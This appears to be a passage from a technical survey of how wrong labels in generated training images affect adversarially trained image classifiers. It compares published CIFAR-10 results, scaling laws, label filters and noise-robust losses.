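Extra capacity clearly helps with a different problem, training images that show no recognisable object. In one experiment, Gowal and colleagues treated images from BigGAN as the "real" data. They trained networks on a set in which 99 per cent of the images were blurry samples from a Gaussian and only 1 per cent came from BigGAN. When that 1 per cent covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16's robust accuracy on new BigGAN images was 17.37 points higher than that of the much smaller ResNet-18. A large network can apparently learn from a small share of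 useful images. This doesn't show that it can cope equally well with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat".

Sehwag and colleagues used a labeller better than the 95.68 per cent one, labelling DDPM images with a classifier that was 99.0 per cent accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. A WRN-34-10 trained on ten million of their images reached 60.6 per cent robust accuracy, almost the same as Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 with one million. The networks, training methods and amounts of data all differ, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit from the better labels, but it shows no sign of a large one. There was also no sign of a large benefit from better labels when a classifier's labels replaced human ones on SVHN.

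### Pseudo-labels and requested classes

Wang and colleagues compared the two ways of labelling images generated by EDM. They trained WRN-28-10 networks on one million images that carried either the requested class or a pseudo-label from a classifier with 96.15 per cent test accuracy. The table shows clean and robust accuracy, in per cent, for different numbers of sampling steps.

| Steps | Requested class: FID | Clean | Robust | Pseudo-label: FID | Clean | Robust |
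|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 88.00 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 89.40 | 61.92 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 89.44 | 62.24 |

With 20 steps, the set labeled with requested classes gave 1.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.9 points more robust accuracy than the other set. The sets differ in their images as well as their labels, because EDM generated the first with a class setting and the second without one. The first set has the better FID, so its better images may explain the result.

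FID can't be the whole explanation, though. The images sampled in ten steps with a requested class have an FID of 2.48, which is worse than the 1.96 of the pseudo-labelled images sampled in 20 steps, yet they gave 1.2 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points more robust accuracy. Five repeated runs of the best setting had standard deviations of 0.15 points in clean accuracy and 0.12 in robust accuracy, so the clean difference is well beyond chance, and the robust difference probably is too.

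The remaining difference is less clearly due to the labels. Both sets contained only the images that a classifier had scored highest. This selection must have removed most images that looked ambiguous to the classifier, so the noise rate among the pseudo-labels was probably well below the classifier's test error of 3.85 per cent. If the score measures how well an image fits its requested class, the selected images with requested classes have an advantage, because the generator and the classifier have to agree on the label, which removes some confident mistakes that a classifier alone would miss. But EDM may also generate clearer or more varied animals when given a class, in ways that FID doesn't measure.

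To test whether the advantage comes from the images or their labels, one could take the images generated with a requested class, replace their labels with the classifier's predictions, and train again. If the accuracy stayed the same, the advantage would come from the images. The test would be most informative on an unselected set, where the requested classes and the predictions disagree more often.

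**CIFAR-100.** Pseudo-labels should do more harm with a hundred classes, because the labellers are right on only about 80 per cent of test images. The clean accuracy results fit this expectation. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 gained 3.5 points of robust accuracy from a million pseudo-labelled DDPM images, but its clean accuracy was 60.46 per cent, slightly below the 60.86 of an earlier model trained without them. Sehwag and colleagues used a million images from a later, class-conditional version of DDPM. Their robust accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 27.8 to 31.2 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 58.4 to 65.9.

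Wrong labels would produce this pattern under TRADES, the loss Gowal and colleagues used, because only its clean term depends on the labels. But the two teams used different networks and losses, and the choice of loss alone can raise either clean or robust accuracy by several points while lowering the other, so the pattern is only weak evidence that wrong labels are the cause.

Comparisons between GANs suggest the opposite. Sehwag and colleagues took a million images from each of seven generators and trained ResNet-18 networks on them without any real images. When a generator couldn't take a class as input, they labelled its images with their 99.0 per cent accurate classifier. The table gives clean accuracy after ordinary training and robust accuracy after adversarial training, both as percentages on real test images.

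| Generator | Labels | FID | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Classifier | 3.17 | 94.8 | 53.1 |
| StyleGAN | Requested class | 2.92 | 91.2 | 45.0 |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 12.96 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 11.26 | 92.7 | 39.6 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Requested class | 4.30 | 87.4 | 33.7 |
| NDA | Requested class | 12.61 | 84.9 | 33.4 |
| DiffBigGAN | Requested class | 4.61 | 86.7 | 32.4 |

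Each of the three sets labelled by a classifier gave better clean accuracy than any of the four labelled with the requested classes, even though two of the three have a very poor FID. One possible reason is that these GANs often miss the requested class, while an excellent classifier labels what they actually produce. If so, requested classes are the better labels for EDM, and a good classifier's labels are better for a weaker model.

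Another possible explanation doesn't involve labels. Sehwag and colleagues' measure ARC reflects how hard it is to tell generated images from real ones under attack, and the seven generators ranked in the same order by ARC as by robust accuracy. ARC uses no labels, so differences in label quality were evidently too small to change an order based on the images alone. ARC predicted clean accuracy less well. StyleGAN ranked second by ARC, but two of the GANs with classifier labels that ranked below it had higher clean accuracy. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could a lack of variety in StyleGAN's images.

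### Poor images or poor labels

Sampling in only five steps is a good test case because it can produce both bad images and images of the wrong class. When the requested classes served as labels, going from 20 steps to five lowered the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' networks by 5.6 points and their clean accuracy by 2.2 points. With pseudo-labels, the drops were 5.3 and 1.8 points. A classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the finished images, so generating the wrong class can't cause a wrong label there. The losses are nearly equal, so images of the wrong class probably explain little of the damage, at least after selection. The classifier may make more mistakes on bad images, which would affect both sets.

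Even the five-step images raised robust accuracy by about three points. The same network reached only 54.37 per cent without generated data.

We can almost entirely rule out random label errors in the BigGAN data. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on BigGAN images alone, and its robust accuracy was 43.34 per cent on real test images but about 95 per cent on new BigGAN images. No classifier can predict random label errors on images it hasn't seen, so if more than about 5 per cent of the BigGAN labels had been wrong at random, accuracy on the new BigGAN images would have been lower. The low accuracy on real images must therefore come mainly from the BigGAN images themselves, or from label errors systematic enough for the network to learn. Training on DDPM images gave a much smaller gap, with 58.43 per cent on real images and about 64 per cent on new generated images.

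Mixed with original photographs in the best proportion, the generators in Gowal and colleagues' comparison gave these results for WRN-28-10, against 54.44 per cent without generated data:

| Source of one million images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
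| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The blurry Gaussian images helped when photographs made up between 50 and 90 per cent of each batch, and were most useful at 80 per cent. Below 50 per cent, robust accuracy dropped. StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM and raised clean accuracy more, by up to 3.45 points compared with 2.05 for DDPM, but it was less useful for robustness. Sehwag and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell slightly, from 53.1 to 52.5 per cent, when they added ten million StyleGAN images to the photographs. Label errors could contribute to these differences, but neither team measured them.

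### Selected and unselected images

If wrong labels did serious harm, removing suspicious images should help. Wang and colleagues' results offer only a confounded comparison, because the unselected sets were also larger. WRN-28-10 reached 63.35 per cent robust accuracy with one million selected images. With unselected images, whose labels were not checked, it reached 64.05 per cent using five million and 64.53 per cent using 50 million. Clean accuracy stayed between 91.1 and 91.3 per cent.

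But the network also sees each image less often in the larger sets (about three times with five million images, instead of 14), so it has less chance to memorise a wrong label. The proportion of photographs may also have changed, because Wang and colleagues give 20 per cent for sets above one million images in their general set-up but 30 per cent as the default for these experiments. The comparison does show that the extra images helped more than the selection. A run with one million unselected images would have shown how much the selection itself helped.

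Selecting generated images for realism has a modest effect on robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to tell DDPM images from photographs under attack, and used the output to score six million DDPM images. They sorted the images by score into ten equal groups and trained on each group together with the original photographs. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the most and the least realistic group. But keeping the best ten million out of 15 million images improved robust accuracy by an average of only 0.5 points against one type of attack and 0.2 against the other. The scores ignore labels, so a realistic image of a dog labelled "cat" would still score well.

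### Larger training sets and the record

The highest published accuracies on CIFAR-10 rose quickly as researchers used better generators and more images. All the models in the table are Wide ResNets, and all figures are for the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Source | Generated data | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million images from DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
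| Wang and colleagues | 50 million images from EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, no photographs | 300 million images from three generators | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best model | 500 million samples from the same 300 million images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last figure was a record when Bartoldson and colleagues published it in 2024, but later models may have passed it. Their best network has 366 million weights. A network with 79 million weights, trained with about the same computation as Wang and colleagues' record model, reached 71.59 per cent. Both networks trained on one photograph for every seven generated images.

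Bartoldson and colleagues do not describe any filtering of their generated images, and they do not explain the labelling in detail. The FIDs of their EDM sets match those of Wang and colleagues' class-conditional images, so each label is probably the class requested from the generator. If so, the three highest figures in the table all come from training on tens or hundreds of millions of unchecked labels.

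The model trained without photographs had no correctly labelled originals to dilute the wrong labels, but it still classified 93.27 per cent of the unaltered test photographs correctly. Wrong labels therefore can't have lowered its clean accuracy by more than the remaining 6.73 points, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even with perfect labels. Their effect on robust accuracy could in principle be much larger, because the model misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images and any share of those errors could come from wrong labels.

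Results on other datasets varied more. On SVHN, a million pseudo-labelled DDPM images raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 56.83 to 60.90 per cent, and 50 million EDM images with requested classes raised it to 64.01. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached much higher robust accuracy with an EDM trained on the full ImageNet collection (31.30 per cent) than with one trained on TinyImageNet alone (23.40). On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, five million generated images added 0.9 points to the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 and almost nothing to that of the smaller ResNet-50.

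Testing with attacks can overestimate robustness, but generated data also improve certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. Sehwag and colleagues used generated data to reach 66.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean limit of 110/255. The same kind of certified training had reached 58.6 per cent without extra data and 63.8 per cent with 500,000 real images from the web.

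### A scaling law without a label term

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. They made seven generated sets with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, partly by changing the number of sampling steps, and trained eight sizes of network on them. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, one of their fitted formulas is

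$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where L is the TRADES loss on the test set. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it sets the limit for an enormous network with unlimited data. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

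They converted losses into accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results. This gives a limit on robust accuracy of about 90 per cent at an FID of 0, 83 per cent at 1.82 and 76 per cent at 6.79. These figures are for a PGD attack that gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, and they extrapolate well beyond any network trained so far.

The formula fits the results from the worst images poorly, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried a second one, in which low quality limits how much a network can gain from more images. With their rounded values, quality starts to limit the network more than quantity does at roughly 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54, 30 million for 6.79 and a billion for 1.82. With five-step images, most of any increase in computation should go to a larger network, whereas with good images the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates.

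Neither formula has a term for label errors, which matters because FID can stay almost the same while the labels get much worse, as it did for Peng and Jin's generators. The scaling law would put the limit on robust accuracy at 80 per cent for both the generator trained on the ordinary labels and the one trained with half its labels wrong. In the sets with few sampling steps, label errors may have risen and fallen with FID, in which case the FID terms include some of the harm done by wrong labels.

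The limit of 90 per cent needs the same caution. Bartoldson and colleagues plausibly connect it with attacked images that people can't classify correctly either. But if their generated sets all had a similar share of wrong labels, the constant 0.48 in the fit would include the resulting loss. An FID of 0 in the formula would then mean perfect images with the usual label errors, and better labels might raise the limit.

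A label term could take one of two forms, depending on whether the errors are uniform or systematic. Uniform errors act mainly like a smaller dataset, so they belong in the second term. With ten classes and 20 per cent noise, a trainer needs about 1.65 times as many images as with correct labels. According to the first formula, this noise would lower robust accuracy by just over one point at 50 million images with an FID of 1.82, and more images would make up for the loss. Systematic errors belong in the third term, because more images of the same kind only repeat them.

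### An experiment with known noise rates

None of these experiments varied the labels at known rates while keeping the images fixed. Gowal and colleagues' test with different labellers came closest, but the noise rates are unknown and so is the pattern of the errors. A better experiment would run as follows:

1. Generate one million images with a requested class and keep those on which the request and a good classifier agree. Have people audit a sample to measure the noise that remains.
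2. Make copies of the set with 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the labels changed, and leave the images alone.
3. At each rate, change the labels in three ways: at random, by swapping similar classes such as cat and dog, and by copying the mistakes of a weak classifier, so that similar images get the same wrong label.
4. Train the same network on every copy, with the same proportion of correctly labelled photographs, and measure clean and robust accuracy for each class.

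That makes 13 sets, including the unaltered one. With five runs each and the variation that Wang and colleagues observed, the experiment could detect differences in robust accuracy of about 0.2 points. It wouldn't need much compute by the standards of the field. On the hardware that Gowal and colleagues used, the 65 runs would take about a day with a ResNet-18 or a week with a WRN-28-10.

Under TRADES, 20 per cent uniform label noise should act roughly like raising β from 5 to 6.4. When Wang and colleagues raised β to 6 and to 7 with other settings unchanged, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points. Noise also reduces the effective size of the dataset, so the total loss of robust accuracy might be a few points at one million images. The same rate of errors copied from a weak classifier could reduce robust accuracy much more. The worst case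 allowed by theory is a loss of 40 points, but the small losses in Gowal and colleagues' experiment make anything close to that unlikely.

The experiment would be worth repeating with plain PGD training, in which the label also guides the attack, and with a set of 50 million images. The network would hardly ever see an image in the larger set more than twice. If random errors did much less harm there, memorisation would be the likely cause of the difference, although the larger set would also average out more of the noise. Errors copied from the weak classifier should do about the same harm at both sizes.

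## Finding suspect labels and training despite them

Until someone runs such an experiment, a trainer has to deal with wrong labels without knowing how many there are or what pattern they follow. The trainer can remove suspect images before training, or train in a way that makes wrong labels less harmful. Generated images are easy to replace, so a filter can discard many correctly labeled images as long as it keeps those the classifier learns most from.

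### Selection by classifier confidence

The usual filter scores every image with a classifier and keeps the images that best fit their labels. Its effect on the noise rate is

$$\eta_{\text{after}}=\eta\times\frac{\text{share of wrong labels kept}}{\text{share of images kept}}$$

Suppose that 3 per cent of five million images, or 150,000, have wrong labels, and that the filter keeps one million images, as Wang and colleagues did. If the filter's scores are unrelated to the errors, 30,000 errors remain and the noise rate is still 3 per cent. If the filter removes 90 per cent of the errors, 15,000 remain, but the noise rate only halves, to 1.5 per cent, because the filter also removes 80 per cent of the images.

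Discarding fewer images can work better. If two-thirds of the errors are among the 500,000 lowest-scoring images, discarding just those leaves 50,000 errors in 4.5 million images, or 1.1 per cent. But filtering raises the noise rate if the classifier makes the same mistakes as the generator. For example, a filter that keeps 30 per cent of the errors but only 20 per cent of the images raises the rate from 3 to 4.5 per cent.

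Strict selection also makes it harder to place the class boundaries, because the images that a classifier is most confident about tend to lie far from them. Suppose that two classes lie along a line in bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, and the most confident fifth of each class lies more than 1.84 from it. With ε = 0.5, any boundary between −1.34 and 1.34 classifies all of these points correctly, even under attack, so they give almost no information about which boundary in that range is better. On the full distribution, however, a boundary at 1.34 has a robust error of 42 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the best boundary.

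Real training sets also contain photographs, which help place the boundary. Still, there is some evidence that hard generated images are useful. As Wang and colleagues added more generated images, accuracy on the training images fell while accuracy on the test images rose. They concluded that EDM produces images that are hard to classify robustly, and that these images help. Some hard images do harm, such as those an attack can turn into another class. A confidence score can't separate the useful hard images from the mislabelled ones, since both score low.

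### The training loss

Small-loss selection uses the network being trained to filter its own training data. Networks learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a mislabelled image usually has a high loss. The trainer updates the weights only on images with a low loss and discards or relabels the rest.

Adversarial training weakens this signal. Before the attack, the cat labelled "dog" in the earlier example had a loss of 2.5, compared with only 0.1 if it had the right label, so the error is easy to spot. The attack raised its loss to 4.6. But under attack, a correctly labelled cat that is easy to fool might have a probability of 2 per cent for "cat" and a loss of 3.9, nearly as high as that of the mislabelled one.

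Computing the loss on unaltered images helps but doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues plotted this loss for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. With 20 per cent random label errors, many correctly and incorrectly labelled images had the same loss, so a good threshold was hard to find. When 40 per cent of the labels were wrong and each had been switched to a neighbouring class, the two groups overlapped too much for the loss to separate them. The best threshold also depends on the rate and type of noise, which the trainer usually doesn't know.

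A low noise rate makes high loss a less reliable sign of a wrong label. Suppose that 2 per cent of 50,000 labels are wrong and that all 1,000 of them have a high loss. If 15 per cent of the correctly labelled images also have a high loss, they add 7,350 suspects, and only 12 per cent of all suspects are mislabelled. The 15 per cent is realistic, since 18 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images were too hard for the smallest architecture that Lee and Chung tested.

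Very large generated sets have an advantage here because a network that trains on 50 million images, and uses most of them only once or twice, computes the loss on most images before it can memorise their labels.

### The number of attack steps

Zhu and colleagues propose counting the PGD steps needed to make the network's prediction differ from the assigned label, and they call this number κ. If the prediction already differs from the label, κ is 0. If a ten-step attack fails to make them differ, κ is 10.

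If the network still recognises a mislabelled image of a cat as a cat, the image has κ = 0, and the method is no better than checking whether the network agrees with the label. The method gives extra information when the network has memorised the wrong label, because adversarial training tends to leave such images close to the decision boundary. One or two steps are then often enough to change the prediction, compared with many more for a typical, correctly labelled image of a cat.

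On CIFAR-10, κ separated right from wrong labels better than the loss did. It worked for 20 per cent random errors and for 40 per cent errors between neighbouring classes, where the loss failed. Zhu and colleagues present this as density plots, and we can't tell from these how many errors a given threshold would catch. They also computed κ for the network's own predictions on 2,000 test images. Most images had κ = 10, and these predictions were usually right. Accuracy was low for κ between 0 and 6.

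κ confuses wrong labels with unusual images, just as confidence does. A correctly labelled deer against a confusing background had κ = 2. The count also depends on the network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* measured when images first failed during a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1. For an ordinarily trained network in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), most images failed after the first step. A network adversarially trained at the same ε gave widely scattered results, and with one trained at ε = 0.2, many images survived the whole attack. A filter based on κ therefore needs a network of intermediate robustness, and a threshold chosen for that network.

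### CLIP and learned selection

For text-to-image data, a common filter is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned web images. CLIP turns an image x and a text t into vectors u(x) and v(t), and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{u(x)\cdot v(t)}{\|u(x)\|\,\|v(t)\|}$$

The trainer scores each image against a description of every class and keeps the image if the requested class scores highest, or if that class's score passes a threshold. This works well for finding images that don't match their prompts, but it won't catch wrong labels caused by ambiguous prompts unless the description is more specific than the prompt. For example, a picture of a construction crane matches "a photo of a crane" well, but it should match "a crane, a wading bird" poorly.

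CLIP may work poorly on very small images. Li, Mao and Matsui (2025), in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images*, corrected CIFAR-100 labels, 70 per cent of which were wrong, by comparing each photograph with generated images of every class. When they used CLIP for the comparison, the classifier trained on the corrected labels reached 40.7 per cent accuracy, below the 44.4 per cent reached without correction. When they instead used an ordinary network trained on the noisy labels, the classifier reached 46.1 per cent. This test compared images with images instead of with text, so it is only indirect evidence about CLIP filtering.

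Filters based on CLIP or confidence follow fixed rules. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, studied how to learn the selection instead. A small network gives every training image a weight w. The trainer takes one step with the weighted images, measures the loss on a small validation set, and adjusts the weights so that this loss would have been lower. In simplified form, the weight of image i changes by an amount proportional to

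$$a_i-\bar a,\qquad a_i=\bar\gamma\cdot g_i$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on image i, γ̄ is the gradient on the validation images, and ā is the weighted average of a over the batch. Training on a dog labelled "cat" tends to increase the loss on the validation images, so that image's weight should fall. This could even catch systematic errors, provided the validation labels are right and the validation set includes similar images.

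In practice, the simple version did no better than training without selection. As a few images gain weight, they raise ā, which makes it harder for the others to keep theirs. Du and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a single image eventually ends up with all the weight. In their experiments, one image in a batch of 64 or 256 had between a twentieth and a quarter of the weight. If one image in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the rest share the remainder equally, the batch is equivalent to only about 14 equally weighted images, and the selection network learns from very noisy gradients.

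Larger batches reduced the problem, but only helped much when the selection network also received better information, such as where an image lies relative to the training and validation data. With both changes, accuracy across four datasets improved by an average of 5.49 per cent over no selection and 2.89 per cent over the best competing method. These experiments concern ordinary classification. For adversarial training, the validation loss would presumably have to include an attack, which would require considerably more computation.

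### Soft labels and relabelling

A classifier that labels generated images computes a probability for every class, and the usual procedure throws away all but the highest. A soft label keeps them. With q_j for the labeller's probability of class j and p_j for that of the network in training, the loss becomes

$$L=-\sum_j q_j\ln p_j$$

For an image that is 60 per cent cat and 40 per cent dog, a hard label trains the network to output 100 per cent "cat", while a soft label trains it to output the same 60–40 split. Soft labels suit ambiguous images but don't help with confident mistakes. If a labeller gives a cat 97 per cent "dog", the soft label is almost the same as the hard label.

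*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* proposes a remedy for robust overfitting that automatically adjusts the labels of attacked photographs. The remedy improved performance consistently across several models and datasets. Training on a million or more generated images leaves little robust overfitting to prevent, so the gain would probably be smaller there.

Relabelling replaces a suspect label outright. Zhu and colleagues do this during adversarial training, whenever κ is below one threshold and the loss is above another:

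$$y\leftarrow\arg\max_j f_j(x)\quad\text{if } \kappa<K \text{ and } L>L_0$$

They used it to build a classifier for images that an attacker may have altered. With 20 per cent random errors in its training labels, this classifier labelled fully attacked images better than one trained without relabelling. An ordinary classifier did better than this one when few images had been attacked. Nobody attacks generated images before they are labelled, so an ordinary classifier is the better choice for labelling them.

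Relabelling is risky when most of the flagged labels are correct. In the earlier example of an audit combined with classifier flags, only 15 of 38 flagged images had wrong labels. Replacing all 38 labels with the classifier's predictions would correct at most 15 errors and introduce 23 new ones. Discarding the 38 images would remove all 15 errors without adding any. Relabelling makes sense for photographs that are hard to replace, but for generated images it is usually better to discard the flagged ones and generate more.

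### Loss correction

If we know which classes get mixed up and how often, we can build this into the loss. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, trace the idea to Natarajan and colleagues, who proposed a version for two classes in 2013. Patrini and colleagues extended it to many classes by estimating the transition matrix T. In the form known as forward correction, the network predicts the true class, and T converts this into a prediction of the assigned label ỹ:

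$$L=-\ln\sum_i T_{i\tilde y}\,p_i(x)$$

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of cats carry the label "dog", 30 per cent of dogs carry the label "cat", and all trucks are labelled correctly. For a picture labelled "dog", a network assigns probabilities of 90 per cent to cat, 8 per cent to dog and 2 per cent to truck. The probability of the label "dog" is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.08, or about 0.33. Using this probability in the loss instead of 0.08 lowers the loss from 2.5 to 1.1 and the upward pull on the "dog" score from 0.92 to 0.09, so the network can go on classifying the picture as a cat.

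The correction should also improve the attack in PGD training. With the ordinary loss, PGD can raise the loss by making the mislabelled cat look more like a cat. With the corrected loss, that raises the loss only to 1.2, whereas making the cat look like a truck can raise it without limit, because a truck would never be labelled "dog". The corrected loss therefore steers PGD towards changes that cause a real mistake. This follows from the formula, but confirming that it makes networks more robust would require an experiment.

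Loss correction suits errors that depend only on the class. If only cats seen from behind are mislabelled, T is wrong for those cats and for all the others. The possible gain is also modest when few labels are wrong. If each class is mistaken for only one other and the best robust error is 30 per cent, the earlier bounds limit the gain from a perfect correction to 1.7 percentage points at a noise rate of 5 per cent and 10 points at 20 per cent. A correction that uses an estimate of T from a small audit would gain less.

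### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the assigned class a target of 1 − ρ instead of 1, and divides the remaining ρ equally among the other K − 1 classes:

$$q_{\tilde y}=1-\rho,\qquad q_j=\frac{\rho}{K-1}\quad (j\ne\tilde y)$$

Wang and colleagues tried several values of ρ with one million EDM images:

| Smoothing ρ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.40% | 62.83% |
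| 0.1 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 0.2 | 91.23% | 63.27% |
| 0.3 | 91.06% | 63.12% |
| 0.4 | 90.82% | 62.87% |

The gain of 0.52 points at ρ = 0.1 is well above the variation between their repeated runs. It may not have come from compensating for wrong labels, because smoothing also keeps the network from becoming overconfident, which can help even when every label is right. *NoiLin* reports almost the same gain on the original CIFAR-10 photographs, which have few label errors. There, smoothing of 0.1 in the weight update raised the best robust accuracy by 0.51 points, from 48.09 to 48.60 per cent. The network and the training method were different, so the close match is partly luck, but the gain clearly doesn't require noisy labels. To find out whether noise matters, one would have to test whether the best ρ rises with the noise rate.

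Label smoothing adds the equivalent of uniform noise to whatever noise is already there, so it doesn't bring the targets closer to the truth on average. But it can limit how much a network gains from fitting a wrong label with great confidence. It should therefore suit scattered random errors better than systematic ones.

### Deliberate noise and self-distillation

The *NoiLin* researchers went further and added wrong labels on purpose. They first studied what wrong labels do in each part of PGD training on CIFAR-10, drawing new ones for every batch:

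- When the wrong labels guided only the attack, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The attack moved these images away from the class boundary, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.
- When the wrong labels entered only the weight update, robust overfitting was much weaker.
- When the same wrong labels were used in both steps, the result was about the same as in the weight update alone, or slightly better.
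- When different images had wrong labels in the two steps, robust accuracy fell slightly.

Their final method starts by giving a random 5 per cent of the images a wrong label, and chooses new images in each epoch. Whenever robust accuracy on a validation set starts to fall, the method multiplies this percentage by 1.1 for PGD training, up to a limit of 60 per cent, or by 1.05 for TRADES, up to 40 per cent.

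Averaged over many epochs, this is the same as label smoothing, but the results are quite different. With a ResNet-18, robust accuracy at the end of training was 43.3 per cent with no remedy, 43.4 with fixed smoothing, 45.2 with smoothing that increased on the same schedule, and 47.9 with NoiLin. The researchers attribute the difference to the changing labels, which make the training data more varied, whereas a smoothed label is the same every time.

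Self-distillation trains a network to agree with its own earlier predictions. Dong and colleagues used a version called temporal ensembling. For every training image, it keeps a running average p̄ of the network's predictions, and adds a penalty when the prediction for the attacked image x' departs from it:

$$\bar p\leftarrow m\,\bar p+(1-m)\,f(x),\qquad L=\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)+w\,\|f(x')-\bar p\|^2$$

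The constant m sets how slowly the average changes, and w sets how much the penalty counts. If the network recognised a cat mislabelled as "dog" early in training, the average still favours "cat" later, when the network would otherwise start to memorise the wrong label. This suits random errors, but if the network learned a systematic error from the start, the average reinforces it.

*NoiLin* compares the two methods on Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent.

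| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.06 | 45.29 |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 52.21 | 50.32 |
| PGD with NoiLin | 52.50 | 50.62 |
| TRADES | 52.54 | 47.95 |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 52.56 | 50.09 |
| TRADES with NoiLin | 53.14 | 50.16 |

Both methods mainly prevent accuracy from falling late in training, and they raise accuracy at the best epoch by at most 1.4 points. NoiLin also helped when the training labels were already wrong, at every random noise rate tested up to 50 per cent.

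Neither method seems well suited to large generated sets. Generated images already prevent robust overfitting, so NoiLin has less benefit to add. With 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images, training with NoiLin reached 59.91 per cent robust accuracy, compared with a published 59.53 per cent for the same images without it. Clean accuracy rose more, from 89.69 to 91.11 per cent, but the baseline came from another team's training run, so other differences between the runs may explain some of the gain. In a set of 50 million images, the network sees most labels only once or twice, so random errors in them already act much like NoiLin's changing labels. Temporal ensembling can't average predictions for an image that the network has seen only once.

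### Losses designed for wrong labels

Some losses are less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy. A loss is called symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. Under uniform noise, the average loss then becomes

$$L_{\text{noisy}}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L_{\text{clean}}+\text{constant}$$

so the network with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. The mean absolute error (MAE), which is 1 − p_y apart from a constant factor, is symmetric. So is the "unhinged" loss, which works on the raw class scores z that the network computes before turning them into probabilities:

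$$L_{\text{unhinged}}=-z_y+\frac1K\sum_k z_k$$

The two losses limit the influence of wrong labels in different ways. Here is the upward pull on the score of the assigned class in the earlier example, where the network gives a correct label 90 per cent and a wrong one 8 per cent:

| Loss | One mislabelled cat | Nine correctly labelled cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MAE | 0.07 | 0.81 |
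| Unhinged, ten classes | 0.90 | 8.10 |

With MAE, labels to which the network assigns low probability have almost no effect on training. This protects against wrong labels but also slows learning, because every label has low probability at the start. With the unhinged loss, correct labels keep influencing training after the network has learned them, so they continue to outweigh the wrong ones.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues combine the two in a loss called α-MAE:

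$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{unhinged}}+\alpha K(1-p_y)$$

They tested it in ordinary training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. With structured noise, the errors went to similar classes.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | MAE | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none added | 93.5 | 88.8 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 69.7 | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% structured | 85.8 | 84.5 | 90.1 |
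| CIFAR-10, 40% structured | 75.4 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, none added | 77.3 | 16.7 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 47.8 | 7.3 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% structured | 45.5 | 5.6 | 42.0 |

α-MAE is much better than cross-entropy with heavy uniform noise, but its advantage shrinks or disappears with heavy structured noise. Without added noise it is slightly worse, by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. For a generated set in which 1 or 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, the loss of accuracy could easily exceed the benefit.

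Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, propose a family of losses intended to withstand both label noise and attacks. Two settings, β and λ, control how strongly the loss discounts labels that the network finds improbable. With λ = 0, it is

$$L=\sum_j p_j^{1+\beta}-\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)p_y^{\beta}+\frac1\beta$$

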